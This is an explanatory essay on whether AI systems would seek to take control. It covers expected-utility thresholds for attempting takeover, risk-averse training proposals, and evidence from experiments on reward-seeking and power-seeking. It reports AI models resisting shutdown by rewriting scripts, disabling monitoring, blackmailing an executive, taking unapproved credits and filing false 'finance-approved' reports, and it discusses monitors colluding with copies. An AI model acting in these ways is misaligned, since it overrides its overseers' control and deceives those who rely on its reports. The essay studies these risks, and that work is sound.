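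That reply is fair only as long as we are ignorant of an AI's goals. An estate agent who knows nothing about a buyer might sensibly guess that they would like an extra bedroom, but after an hour's conversation should rely on what the buyer said. Developers choose what an AI learns from and which behaviour to reward, and they can train it to accept being switched off. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of actual AI systems will be anything like random, but he points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. The proofs don't give a probability for any actual system, though, because that probability depends on what the system's training has made it want.

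## How ambitious would an AI have to be to try to take control?

An AI might find power useful and still never try to take it. Thorstad separates three claims that arguments about takeover often run together:

- Goal Realization: some means, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those means.
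- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Each claim is stronger than the one before. Goal Realization concerns only what would help an agent, while Goal Pursuit concerns what the agent will do. Thorstad, for example, has uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank to get it. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also specifies how far the agent will go. Many people, like Thorstad, work for a monthly salary, but far fewer commit robbery for money, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over everybody else.

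He adds that most people would find world domination unappealing even if they expected to succeed. The evidence for this is thin, because almost nobody has ever had a realistic chance of dominating the world. But a small error in an AI's goals, such as wanting to water the plants slightly too often, wouldn't be enough to cause a catastrophe. The AI would have to care far too little about the harm of disempowering people, or care so much about something else that the harm seemed worth it.

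### Carlsmith's conditions

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith listed what would have to be true of an AI for it to try to take control, and grouped these conditions under agency, motivation and incentives.

The agency conditions are that the AI can make plans and choose between them, that a plan actually drives its behaviour, that it sticks to the plan long enough to carry it out, and that it considers seizing power at all. An earlier version, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, observes that someone you ask for a coffee probably won't even consider taking over the world to make sure you get it.

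To be motivated to take control, an AI has to care about some outcome in the world and look far enough ahead to have time to gain power and then use it. An AI that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes might benefit from breaking into extra computers, but it may not have time.

The incentive condition is that the AI's best plan for seizing power looks better to it than its best alternative. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and if she did, she would have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her job and salary, how much she would value $10 million and a life on the run, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

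Companies want AI systems that can run a business or carry out a research project, so Carlsmith expects them to build agents that meet the agency and motivation conditions, or come close. He is much less sure that these agents' incentives will favour trying to take control, and admits that some of his earlier work treated this question too loosely.

### A threshold for trying

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, proposed that the likelihood of AI aggression depends mainly on how much an AI expects to get from cooperating, compared with what it would get if aggression succeeded or failed. If the AI maximises expected utility, we can write this as a formula.

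Let p be the AI's own estimate of its chance of success, and let u_success, u_fail and u_comply be how much it values a successful attempt, a failed attempt and going on obeying. An attempt has an expected utility of p × u_success + (1 − p) × u_fail. The AI will try only if this is greater than u_comply, which means that:

p > (u_comply − u_fail) / (u_success − u_fail)

Only the relative sizes of these values matter, so we can set failure at 0 and success at 1. The threshold is then simply u_comply. Three imagined AIs show how much it can vary:

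- A gardening AI wants the lawns it looks after to be healthy. Ruling the world would improve them only slightly, so obeying is worth 0.99.
- A medical AI wants to cure as many diseases as possible. Its owners give it a good laboratory but overrule many of its plans, so obeying is worth 0.6.
- A paperclip AI wants as many paperclips as possible. Its owners let it make a few, so obeying is worth 0.001.

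| AI's estimate of its chance of success | Gardening AI (0.99) | Medical AI (0.6) | Paperclip AI (0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |
| 1% | Obeys | Obeys | Tries |
| 70% | Obeys | Tries | Tries |
| 99.5% | Tries | Tries | Tries |

So how ambitious an AI must be before it tries to take control depends on its chance of winning. The paperclip AI will try even if that chance is one in a hundred, while the barely ambitious gardening AI will try only if it is almost certain to win.

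The threshold also depends on what happens if the attempt fails. If the medical AI's owners would respond with a few new restrictions, an outcome it rates at 0.5, its threshold falls from 60% to 20%. If they would respond in a way it rates at −1, its threshold rises to 80%.

An AI with modest goals may also have nothing to lose. Suppose the gardening AI learns that its owners are about to switch it off and pave over the lawns. Obeying is now worth no more to it than trying to take control and failing, so its threshold drops to zero, although it is no more ambitious than before. Thornley and MacAskill (*Risk-Averse AIs*, 2026) think many misaligned AIs would be in this position, because people would modify or shut down any AI that openly pursued a goal they didn't want.

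In a discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, readers disagreed about how much an AI could gain by obeying people instead of trying to take control. One argued that an AI that wanted paperclips could buy an enormous number of them by lawfully selling its services, and would avoid a war in which people and other AI systems would have strong reasons to fight back. Another thought the best peaceful option would be worth almost nothing to the AI, because its values would have so little in common with ours. The lawful route is available only if people let AI systems keep and spend what they earn, and people have not yet decided whether to allow that.

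### Goals that are easy to satisfy

The gardening AI is fairly safe because obeying already gives it nearly everything it wants. But Bostrom imagined an AI that only had to make at least one paperclip and took over the world anyway, so that it could check again and again that it had really made one. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that taking over makes sense for such an AI only if it has almost nothing to lose by trying. If the AI is already 99.9% sure that its paperclip exists, and a failed takeover would get the paperclip destroyed, even a 1% risk of failure would make the attempt a mistake.

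An AI's other goals can also keep it from trying to take control. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make one paperclip and also to spend the coming week with their family. They could make absolutely sure of the paperclip by taking over the world, but that would require a month of hacking and building, so they stay with their family and accept a little uncertainty about the paperclip.

An easily satisfied AI might still try to take control if success became almost certain, or if people stopped giving it the little it wanted. Shulman suggested that if developers can't make AI reliably safe, they might still reduce the danger by building systems whose demands people can easily meet, and by making credible commitments to those systems.

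### Paying an AI not to rebel

An AI's attitude to risk affects how much people would have to offer it not to try to take control. Thornley and MacAskill consider a misaligned AI that thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If twice as many resources are always worth twice as much to it, people would have to offer it more than half the universe, and it probably wouldn't believe such an offer.

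They propose training AI to value each extra dollar less than the last. In their main example, the utility of having w dollars is:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

An AI with this utility function values $100 at 0.63, $394 at 0.98, and the whole universe at almost 1. Suppose it again has a 50% chance of taking over, and thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. Trying to take over is worth 0.5. Obeying for a promised payment of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), so obeying becomes the better choice once x reaches about $394. Spread over time, this comes to about 10 cents a day. If the AI were certain of payment, $70 would be enough.

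The developers wouldn't need to match this utility function exactly. An AI with a coefficient 10,000 times smaller would be nearly risk-neutral about bets of around $1,000, but $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, would still buy its cooperation. They also need to avoid making the AI too cautious, because an extremely risk-averse AI might prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394.

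Several things could undermine the plan:

- The AI might be too confident of winning. If it is 99% sure of success and only 95% sure of payment, no offer is large enough, because even unlimited wealth is worth at most 1 to it.
- It might regard human control as the bigger gamble. Thornley and MacAskill warn that an AI which cared only about human welfare, and was risk-averse about it, might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of something worse.
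- It might only pretend to be risk-averse during training, if it already had ambitious goals and understood what its developers were doing.
- Caution that it learned on small bets might not carry over to a real chance of taking over the world, which nobody can safely offer it as practice.

Thornley and MacAskill argue that even an intelligent AI would have no obvious reason to stop preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. This choice also seems foolish, but they say that the preferences behind it are consistent and that nobody could exploit them in the usual ways.

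*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how far such training carries over. The researchers wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models from the Qwen and Gemma families to behave as if they always had the description in front of them. They then tested the models on bets, sometimes in unfamiliar forms, such as having to act through a software tool. On these unfamiliar tests, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, while versions trained on the standard form of the bets did so 46% to 57% of the time. With the Gemma models, the standard training did at least as well, and the larger one became too cautious on every question that tested for the right degree of caution.

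These bets were imaginary, so the results show that training can shift a model's stated preferences, but they are weak evidence of how it would act with a real opportunity to seize power. As a side effect, the training made all four models more inclined to prefer rewards that come soon.

### Short horizons

An AI may be less likely to seek control if its goals are short-term. One that cares only about delivering a coffee in the next five minutes gains nothing from a month-long takeover. Carlsmith thinks much of the work people want from AI is short-term enough for this to help, but some is not, such as managing retirement savings or helping a company grow over five years.

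An AI might also look further ahead than its developers intended. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that learns to avoid harm and interprets this as minimising harm even in the distant future. The faster an AI can gain power and use it, the less far ahead it needs to look. Planning only a day ahead might rule out a takeover by today's systems, but not by one that could do a month's work in an hour. Even now, a short task can leave enough time for a smaller offence, such as breaking into another company's computers to find the answers to a test.

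### Refusing to break rules

An AI might want power and still refuse to lie, steal or kill for it. In the calculation, breaking a rule lowers the value of the outcome whether or not the AI succeeds, which raises its threshold for trying by the same amount. If the medical AI dislikes deception enough to subtract 0.3 from every outcome that involves it, its threshold rises from 60% to 90%. If it subtracts 0.4 or more, it won't try even if it is certain to succeed.

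An AI's reluctance to break certain rules will keep it from taking control only if every route to power breaks one of them. An AI that refuses to lie might still mislead people with carefully chosen truths, and one that refuses to kill might design another AI that is willing to. The more routes an AI has, the more likely it is to find one that its rules don't forbid. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* adds that when an AI has only a few possible routes, such as hacking data centres or lying to people, even fairly rough training against those behaviours might be enough to stop it.

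Developers can't solve the problem by forbidding everything that looks like seeking power, because an AI that runs a company has to win customers and raise money. Carlsmith compares the problem to crime, which societies prevent partly by teaching children that it is wrong and partly by making it hard to get away with. Neither method has to work perfectly if the two work well together.

### How means change the motive

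Ability and motive are separate, but an AI's decision to try to take control depends on both. In the table, all three AIs go from obeying to trying between the first row and the last, although only their chance of success changes. A weak system has little reason to attempt a takeover, whatever it wants. If it then gets more computers, more helpers or weaker opponents, the same goals may give it a good reason.

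The classic argument for expecting an AI takeover concerns an AI at the bottom of the table. Carlsmith points out that if an AI can take over very easily and in many different ways, it needn't worry about failure and can probably find a way that breaks none of its rules. Even a slight preference for being in charge is then enough for it to try. If a takeover is difficult, we need to know much more about what the AI wants and fears before we can predict that it would try.

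Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion from his work on convergence. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser could do better than to have it, whatever its goals, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. So he expects most such agents to be tempted by it, unless they are already doing very well or seeking power has very large downsides. But future AI systems might live among many rivals, as people do, where even the most powerful can't expect to get close to absolute power. Seeking power would then be risky, and might mean giving up other good things, such as a quiet private life. In that case, he says, we may be able to predict little about what the systems will do from the fact that power is useful for most goals.

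He leaves open how many agents would try if they had a limited chance of success and a lot to lose. Suppose, for illustration, that u_comply is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The proportion of AIs that would try then equals their chance of success, so 1% would try if they had a 1% chance of success, and 95% would try if they had a 95% chance. If nearly all AIs were like the paperclip AI, nearly all would try even with a 1% chance of success.

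Rivals might also join an attempt instead of resisting it, and they could do so suddenly. People under a dictator may stay at home for years and then all protest in the same week, because each is safer once others have joined. AI systems that each obeyed because they expected the others to obey could change their behaviour just as suddenly.

### Is good behaviour by weak systems reassuring?

Good behaviour is evidence about an AI's goals only if an AI with worse goals would have behaved differently. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be the gardening AI or the paperclip AI, and it thinks its chance of taking over is 1 in 10,000. Either one would obey, so even a million days of obedience would leave the odds at fifty-fifty. If it obeyed while it believed its chance was 1%, we could rule out the paperclip AI, because the paperclip AI would have tried to take over.

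A weak AI may also behave well because it has never thought of misbehaving. Carlsmith compares this to a sociopath who would happily rob an elderly neighbour but has not considered it. A more intelligent system would be more likely to notice opportunities to misbehave.

The simple formula leaves out another reason for an ambitious AI to behave well while it is weak. If it expects its chances of taking control to improve, obeying now lets it try later. The paperclip AI might therefore pass up a 1% chance of success today if it expected a 50% chance next year.

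Weak systems can give useful evidence when they have a good chance of getting away with something small. If an AI would benefit from extra computing time and could almost certainly take it unnoticed, but doesn't, it is either satisfied with what it has or unwilling to break the rule. This inference holds only if the AI doesn't suspect a test. It also doesn't show what the AI would do for a much larger prize, since someone who would never steal £10 might steal £10 million. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training AI on bets of less than $1,000 and testing it on bets of up to $100,000, but acknowledge a huge gap between those stakes and a real chance of ruling the world.

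Making AI more risk-averse could remove some of the warning signs. A reader of the newsletter from the research organisation Forethought objected that risk-averse systems would rebel only once nobody could stop them, so people would see no failed attempts beforehand. The reply was that people could pay a weak AI to reveal that it was misaligned, which would give the same warning without the damage. A risk-averse AI might well accept such an offer, but an ambitious one that expected to become much stronger would have a reason to refuse and keep behaving well.

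## Does today's training produce ambitious AI?

Whether a real AI will resemble the gardening AI or the paperclip AI depends on its training. Developers train today's language models in two main stages, and a model could acquire a motive in either.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. To do this well for novels, court transcripts and online quarrels, it has to learn how people of many kinds think and act, including people who crave power. This stage doesn't reward the model for achieving anything, but it leaves the model able to imitate many characters.

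In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a faulty program. A grader, usually another program, scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to act as it did in attempts that scored well. Developers use similar methods to make a model polite, honest and unwilling to help with crimes.

A grader scores a model's behaviour without access to the motive behind it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes two systems that learned to do the right thing for the wrong reason. A game-playing program rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. A program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Likewise, a language model might score well because it wants to help its users or because it wants a high score, and the grader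 would treat the two alike.

### Two accounts of how motives arise

On the first account, which Amodei describes and then criticises, reinforcement learning itself teaches a model to seek power. Developers train a model to pursue many goals, such as writing an app or designing a drug, in many environments. If power helps with most goals, the model may learn a general habit of gaining it. It might come to like power for its own sake, or its reasoning about each new task might lead it to seek power as a means. It would then treat the real world as another task and seek power there too.

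Besides the thesis of instrumental convergence, this account requires that training tasks offer chances to gain power and that attempts which take those chances score better. A model repairing a small program has almost no power to gain, but one that runs a simulated company for ten years, with profit as its score, might well learn that more money and wider permissions are worth having. So the account becomes more plausible as developers train models on longer and more open-ended tasks.

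The second account, which Amodei favours, is about character. Models absorb a wide range of humanlike motivations from text, and he thinks later training mostly selects among these characters rather than creating a new goal. Training can also teach a model how to work, so that it doesn't have to derive all its methods from its goal. An apprentice electrician similarly learns both how to get the lights on and never to leave a live wire exposed.

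If this is right, power-seeking is possible but not inevitable. Amodei suggests that a model could pick up a power-hungry personality from fiction, just as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the mastermind is trying to achieve. A model could also do terrible harm without wanting power. For example, it might conclude that humans deserve to die for how they treat animals, or that it is playing a video game in which it has to eliminate everyone else.

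Amodei's best evidence is an experiment at Anthropic. Researchers told Claude not to cheat, but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. After cheating, Claude began to behave destructively in other ways too, and Amodei thinks this was because it had come to see itself as a "bad person". The researchers solved the problem by changing the instructions to say that Claude should cheat because this would help them understand the training tasks. This is hard to explain if training only strengthens whichever actions score well, because the same cheating had different effects depending on what it implied about the model's character. But the experiment used real training environments, so it also suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning can bring out a bad character that nobody intended.

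Amodei worries that training produces all sorts of strange behaviour, and that some of it will be persistent, coherent and destructive. He thinks the many cases of deception and cheating refute the claim that an AI trained to follow instructions could no more turn on people than a robot vacuum cleaner could. But he also thinks that people who say training will inevitably produce an AI that seeks power are mistaking a vague argument about incentives for proof.

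### Did Amodei misstate the first account?

Amodei says the pessimists assume that an AI will be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a clear straw man in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He quotes Yudkowsky, who says that he and others gave the AI in their example only one goal, paperclips, because one goal is easier to explain. An AI that wanted paperclips, staples and giant mechanical clocks would have just as much use for power.

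Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals makes little difference, and Amodei did misdescribe the argument. But the kind of goal matters. An AI that wants to make staples and clocks, like one that wants to make paperclips, could make more of them if it seized power. If an AI also cares about not deceiving people, gaining power by deceit conflicts with that concern, as it did for the medical AI. The criticism therefore doesn't refute Amodei's claim that training can teach a model how to act as well as what to achieve.

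Mowshowitz replies, first, that an AI that cared about virtue or followed strict rules would also want to become more powerful, within the limits its rules set. That may be so, but an AI that gains influence only by honest means, and gives it up when people ask, is not the one that people fear. His second reply is that the psychological complexity of present models is a way of coping with their limitations and will disappear as they improve. He says the same happens to people who become good enough at something. But a chess player who becomes a grandmaster has lost bad habits in chess, and may still want all the same things in the rest of life.

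Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that AI companies reverse the burden of proof by demanding conclusive proof that their work will destroy the world, when they should have to show that it won't. This objection is stronger, because refuting the claim that takeover is inevitable does very little to show that it is unlikely. Amodei partly agrees, since he thinks a credible risk is enough to justify significant sacrifices.

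### Which habits spread in training?

A habit can spread in training without anyone meaning to reward it. Suppose that in 10% of its attempts a model tries to guess what the grader will check. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the others 40%. In a simple picture of training, each round changes the shares of the two kinds of attempt in proportion to their success rates. After one round the model guesses in about 14% of attempts, and after ten rounds in about 86%.

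Researchers have begun to measure such pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, describes mathematically what makes a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a toy model, in which reasoning about reward came to dominate if the training was varied enough, however rare it was at the start.

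Variety in training tasks might matter because it reduces a model's practice at narrow tricks but not at general habits. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts in training, split evenly among the kinds of task. With ten kinds, it gets 1,000 chances to practise a trick that works on only one of them. With a thousand kinds, it gets only ten. In both cases, it gets 10,000 chances to practise a habit that works on every task.

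This supports the first account's claim that varied training teaches general habits, but not its claim that gaining power will be one of them. Pleasing the grader helps in every environment because the grader decides the score, whereas gaining power helps only in some, and a grader can penalise it. Some general habits, such as checking one's work, are harmless.

A model's character before reinforcement learning also affects what it learns. The research group Geodesic illustrates this with toy models of effects such as "rich-get-richer dynamics". Suppose a model solves a problem honestly 300 times in 1,000 attempts and cheats successfully 10 times, and the grader can't tell the difference. Training then reinforces honest work thirty times as often as cheating. The same grader would push a model toward cheating if it started out cheating more often than it worked honestly. Both accounts could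 therefore be partly right, with pretraining supplying the characters and reinforcement learning amplifying some of them.

### Do later stages of training side more with the grader?

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this kind of change in a real model. They took four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of its reinforcement learning, none of which had gone through safety training. They examined whether each version prioritized what the grader would reward or what users and developers wanted.

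The team trained each copy of the model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and textbooks until it believed the claims in them. Just telling a model what its grader prefers would not work well, because it might not believe the claim or might recognise a test. One copy learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. Another learned the reverse. If the first copy then uses single quotation marks much more often than the second, the grader's preferences influence the model more than the leadership's do.

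The documents had to describe a grader and users with conflicting preferences, because a model that learned only about the grader's preferences might assume that users shared them and change its style to please the users.

The team used this method to compare the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader over each of the others grew from the earliest version to the latest. Preferences among the other three changed comparatively little, which suggests that the growth did not come just from later versions being better at absorbing documents. The growth was clear on short programming problems, but smaller and less certain on longer exercises.

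The choice of quotation marks is harmless, so the team also tested honesty. In this test, a model has to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it can't finish its task without it. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the opposite. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

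| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more dishonest than the early one when it believed dishonesty would be rewarded, and more honest when it believed honesty would be. So training had made its honesty depend much more on what it thought the grader wanted, rather than giving it a general preference for breaking promises. A second test, in which a model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

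As a reasonable check on the method, the team trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one users and one leadership. The method mostly identified whom each was trained to please. It did worst with the version meant to please users, which seemed to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The team also examined models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in another model, Kimi K2.5.

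These results may not apply to every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same experiment on Olmo 3, whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 probably went through far less reinforcement learning than o3, so the two findings may be compatible. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that companies give models before release, and the experiment can't show how much of the tendency that training would remove.

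### When would seeking reward lead to seeking power?

None of these experiments found a model that wanted power. A model that cares only about its score may flatter its evaluators and cheat on its tasks without wanting power.

As *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) explains, seeking reward also differs from cheating. The video-game programs that circled endlessly to collect points were cheating, in the sense that they scored highly in a way their designers didn't intend, but they had no concept of reward. A model that doesn't tamper with a test because it expects a grader to notice is seeking reward without cheating.

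Whether a reward-seeker would try to take control depends partly on how far ahead it looks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers an AI that cares only about its reward for the current episode, meaning all the work that shares a single reward. If the episode ends once the AI has built one small piece of software, the AI has no time to disempower anyone. But if it treats its whole working life as one episode, a takeover could be a realistic way to get a high reward.

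The calculation from the previous section implies that an AI would be most tempted to seize control of its grader when honest work would score poorly. Suppose the highest possible score is 1, seizing the grader would secure it, and a failed attempt would score 0. An AI that expects to score 0.95 by honest work will try only if its chance of success is above 95%. If the task is too hard for it and it expects only 0.02 from honest work, a chance just above 2% is enough. This may help to explain why OpenAI's models broke into another company to get the answers to a test. But seizing a grader is a much smaller aim than ruling a country, and it would lead to the larger aim only if the AI expected people to take the reward back and cared about keeping it.

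A reward-seeker might even help people to control AI. Redwood Research expects that one assigned to monitor a copy of itself would report the copy's misbehaviour, because it would be rewarded for the report and gain nothing from the copy's success. This protection could fail if the misbehaviour became too subtle for people to recognise, since the monitor would then expect no reward for reporting it. The copy might also persuade the monitor that the two would share the rewards of a takeover.

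An AI is more dangerous if it wants a high score as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues distinguish an AI that treats reward as an end in itself from one that earns it to avoid retraining or to gain influence later. The second kind would have no reason to please its graders once they no longer had power over it, and it could have any ambition. The o3 experiment can't distinguish between the two, because both act on what they think the grader wants.

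Some models already reason in the way that the second kind would need to. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, unprompted, how its present actions might affect its later training. An AI with bad goals could use such reasoning to protect them by behaving well until training was over. But in the examples they found, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that its developers would share. N8 Programs (2026), in *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them*, reports that GLM-5.3 described resisting shutdown as a pattern that training must not reinforce. These examples fit Amodei's account of character better than they fit a general drive for power, but they come from only a few transcripts, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

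Developers could also make a reward-seeker worse by trying to train the reward-seeking out of it. Redwood Research suggests a test in which developers honestly offer an AI full control of its own training inside a sealed system, to see whether it gives itself the maximum reward. A reward-seeker that believed the offer would probably accept, which would reveal the problem. If the developers then trained it until it stopped accepting, they might just teach it to distrust the offer, or they might produce an AI that gives up reward now to keep its influence over what later systems do. An AI like that is much closer to being ambitious, and much harder to notice. Competition makes this mistake more likely, because a company whose models keep failing the test may fall behind while it looks for a better method.

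### Does training in good conduct carry over?

Developers also try to give models good motives directly. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution that sets out values and the reasons for them, and encourages it to see itself as an ethical person. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that training Claude's character was proving surprisingly powerful and generalised well. He thought it realistic that by the end of the year Claude would almost never go against the spirit of its constitution.

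*Teaching Claude Why*, published by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic in May 2026, provides some of the best evidence for this view. The team trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is very different from facing temptation oneself. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved models' scores on the test, but not their results in separate audits.

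That contrast shows that a good score on a test can mean very little. If a company trains a model on simulated break-ins until it stops breaking in, the model may have learned only to behave well in situations that look like the training. Teaching it why breaking in is wrong seems to work better, at least for the models and tests in the study.

Later experience at Anthropic was less encouraging. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), published in August after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, blamed poor security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither fault amounts to a wish for power, but the first account would lead us to expect the willingness to do harm at an early stage. In December, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026)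 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict Kutasov's results, since some methods can carry over well even if most don't, but it makes Amodei's forecast look too optimistic.

Reward-seeking could be one reason for the difficulty. Højmark and colleagues point out that when developers punish a reward-seeker for lying, it may learn only that graders punish lying in that kind of situation. Some of the same researchers had earlier trained models not to scheme, and found that the training carried over much less well when the models were more aware of their graders. A company could keep correcting a reward-seeker's behaviour in one situation after another without changing its goal.

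## How often do AI systems seek power in tests and in use?

If we can't tell from a model's training what it wants, we can at least count how often it misbehaves. The count has to measure the model's propensities (what it tends to do when it has a choice) rather than its capabilities (what it can do). A locksmith's ability to burgle houses, for example, doesn't show that she would.

In 2024 Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it discover that its developers planned to replace it. According to Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, o1 tried to disable its monitoring in about 5% of tests and to copy itself elsewhere in about 2%. Apollo described these as tests of capability, since they showed that o1 could think of such moves and attempt them. Without the strong wording, it tried to disable its monitoring in less than 1% of tests. To measure propensity,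 researchers have to give a model ordinary work with a tempting shortcut available, without pushing it to take the shortcut.

### Shortcuts in ordinary work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven jobs of this kind. In one, a team is about to exceed its budget for cloud computing, which would slow down its service. The rules allow the agent to scale the service back or ask for an extension. It could also break the rules by taking credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Shortcuts in other jobs included using an account with higher privileges, overriding a maintenance lock and disabling a shutdown control. Each model did every job three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%.

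Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. The other eight models took the shortcut in 2.2% of their runs, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never did. The 5.1% includes some runs in which the model broke no rule, because the rules allowed the shortcut in two of the eight versions. The team's figures imply that about 18 of the 86 cases came from those two versions.

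The differences between versions tell us more about why the models took shortcuts.

| Change to the job | Change in the rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The permitted route no longer works | +15.7 |
| The rules allow the shortcut | +6.2 |
| The rules are vague | +4.8 |
| Success is critical | 0.0 |
| The shortcut is allowed but no longer useful (compared with allowed and useful) | −7.6 |

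Blocking the permitted route raised the number of cases from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. This fits the earlier calculation about when an AI would try to take control, since an agent that can't achieve its goal by obeying has less to lose by breaking a rule. When the route was blocked in the budget job, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and openly reported that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

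The agents usually tried the permitted route first, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. But some final reports were false, including one that described an unapproved transfer as "finance-approved". In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, reminding them of the policy cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested more directly for power-seeking. Seven models managed a Linux computer, and only actions beyond what a task needed counted as power-seeking. For example, an agent asked to set up secure logins would be seeking power if it also added its own key so that it could get back in later. Across 2,800 tasks, an AI judge flagged 51 cases, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of them, or 1.4% of all tasks. The corrected rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6%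 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A low rate might only mean that the judge missed power-seeking. As a positive control, Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and to keep going despite signals to stop, and the judge flagged all 40 of these runs. This shows that the judge could detect blatant power-seeking, but not that it would detect subtle cases. The reviewers also checked only a sample of the tasks the judge had passed, and the team assumed the rest were harmless too.

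Even the highest rate may reflect confusion more than motive. Gemini 2.5 Pro often began the next task in the queue before anyone had told it to, guessing from the task's name what it should do. Threatening models with termination if they failed too many tasks didn't make them seek power more often. The rate was 1% with the threat alone and 2% without it, though both figures are based on only a few cases. Task difficulty seemed to matter more. Models sought power in 8.7% of tasks that took them 16 to 20 turns, but in only 1% of those they finished within five.

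### Blackmail in a staged dilemma

Models have behaved far worse when researchers left them no good options. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, which Chin describes, 16 models from several companies worked with a fictional firm's emails. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down that day. Most of the models resorted to blackmail, spying or something similar in at least some tests. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 96% of the time. Telling the models not to do this reduced the rate, but not to zero.

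The researchers had deliberately removed the less harmful ways for a model to achieve its goal, and they had not seen such behaviour in real use. The study therefore doesn't tell us how often models would behave this way when they have better options. The story is also so neat that a model might recognise it as fiction and act as a villain would. Still, the study showed that safety training could fail under pressure, which nobody could have learned from watching the models answer ordinary emails.

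Recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original blackmail test. But Chin reports that Anthropic has since found other kinds of misbehaviour in high-stakes tests, including secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud.

### Will an AI let people stop it?

The dispute over shutdown began with experiments by Palisade Research in 2025. Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. According to Chin, OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with an explicit instruction to allow it.

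Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the models might have been trying to finish their task rather than to survive. An employee told to finish the accounts tonight might likewise tape over the power switch on hearing that the caretaker will cut the power at six, just to get the accounts done. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say this later analysis indicates that ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to wording explain much of the resistance.

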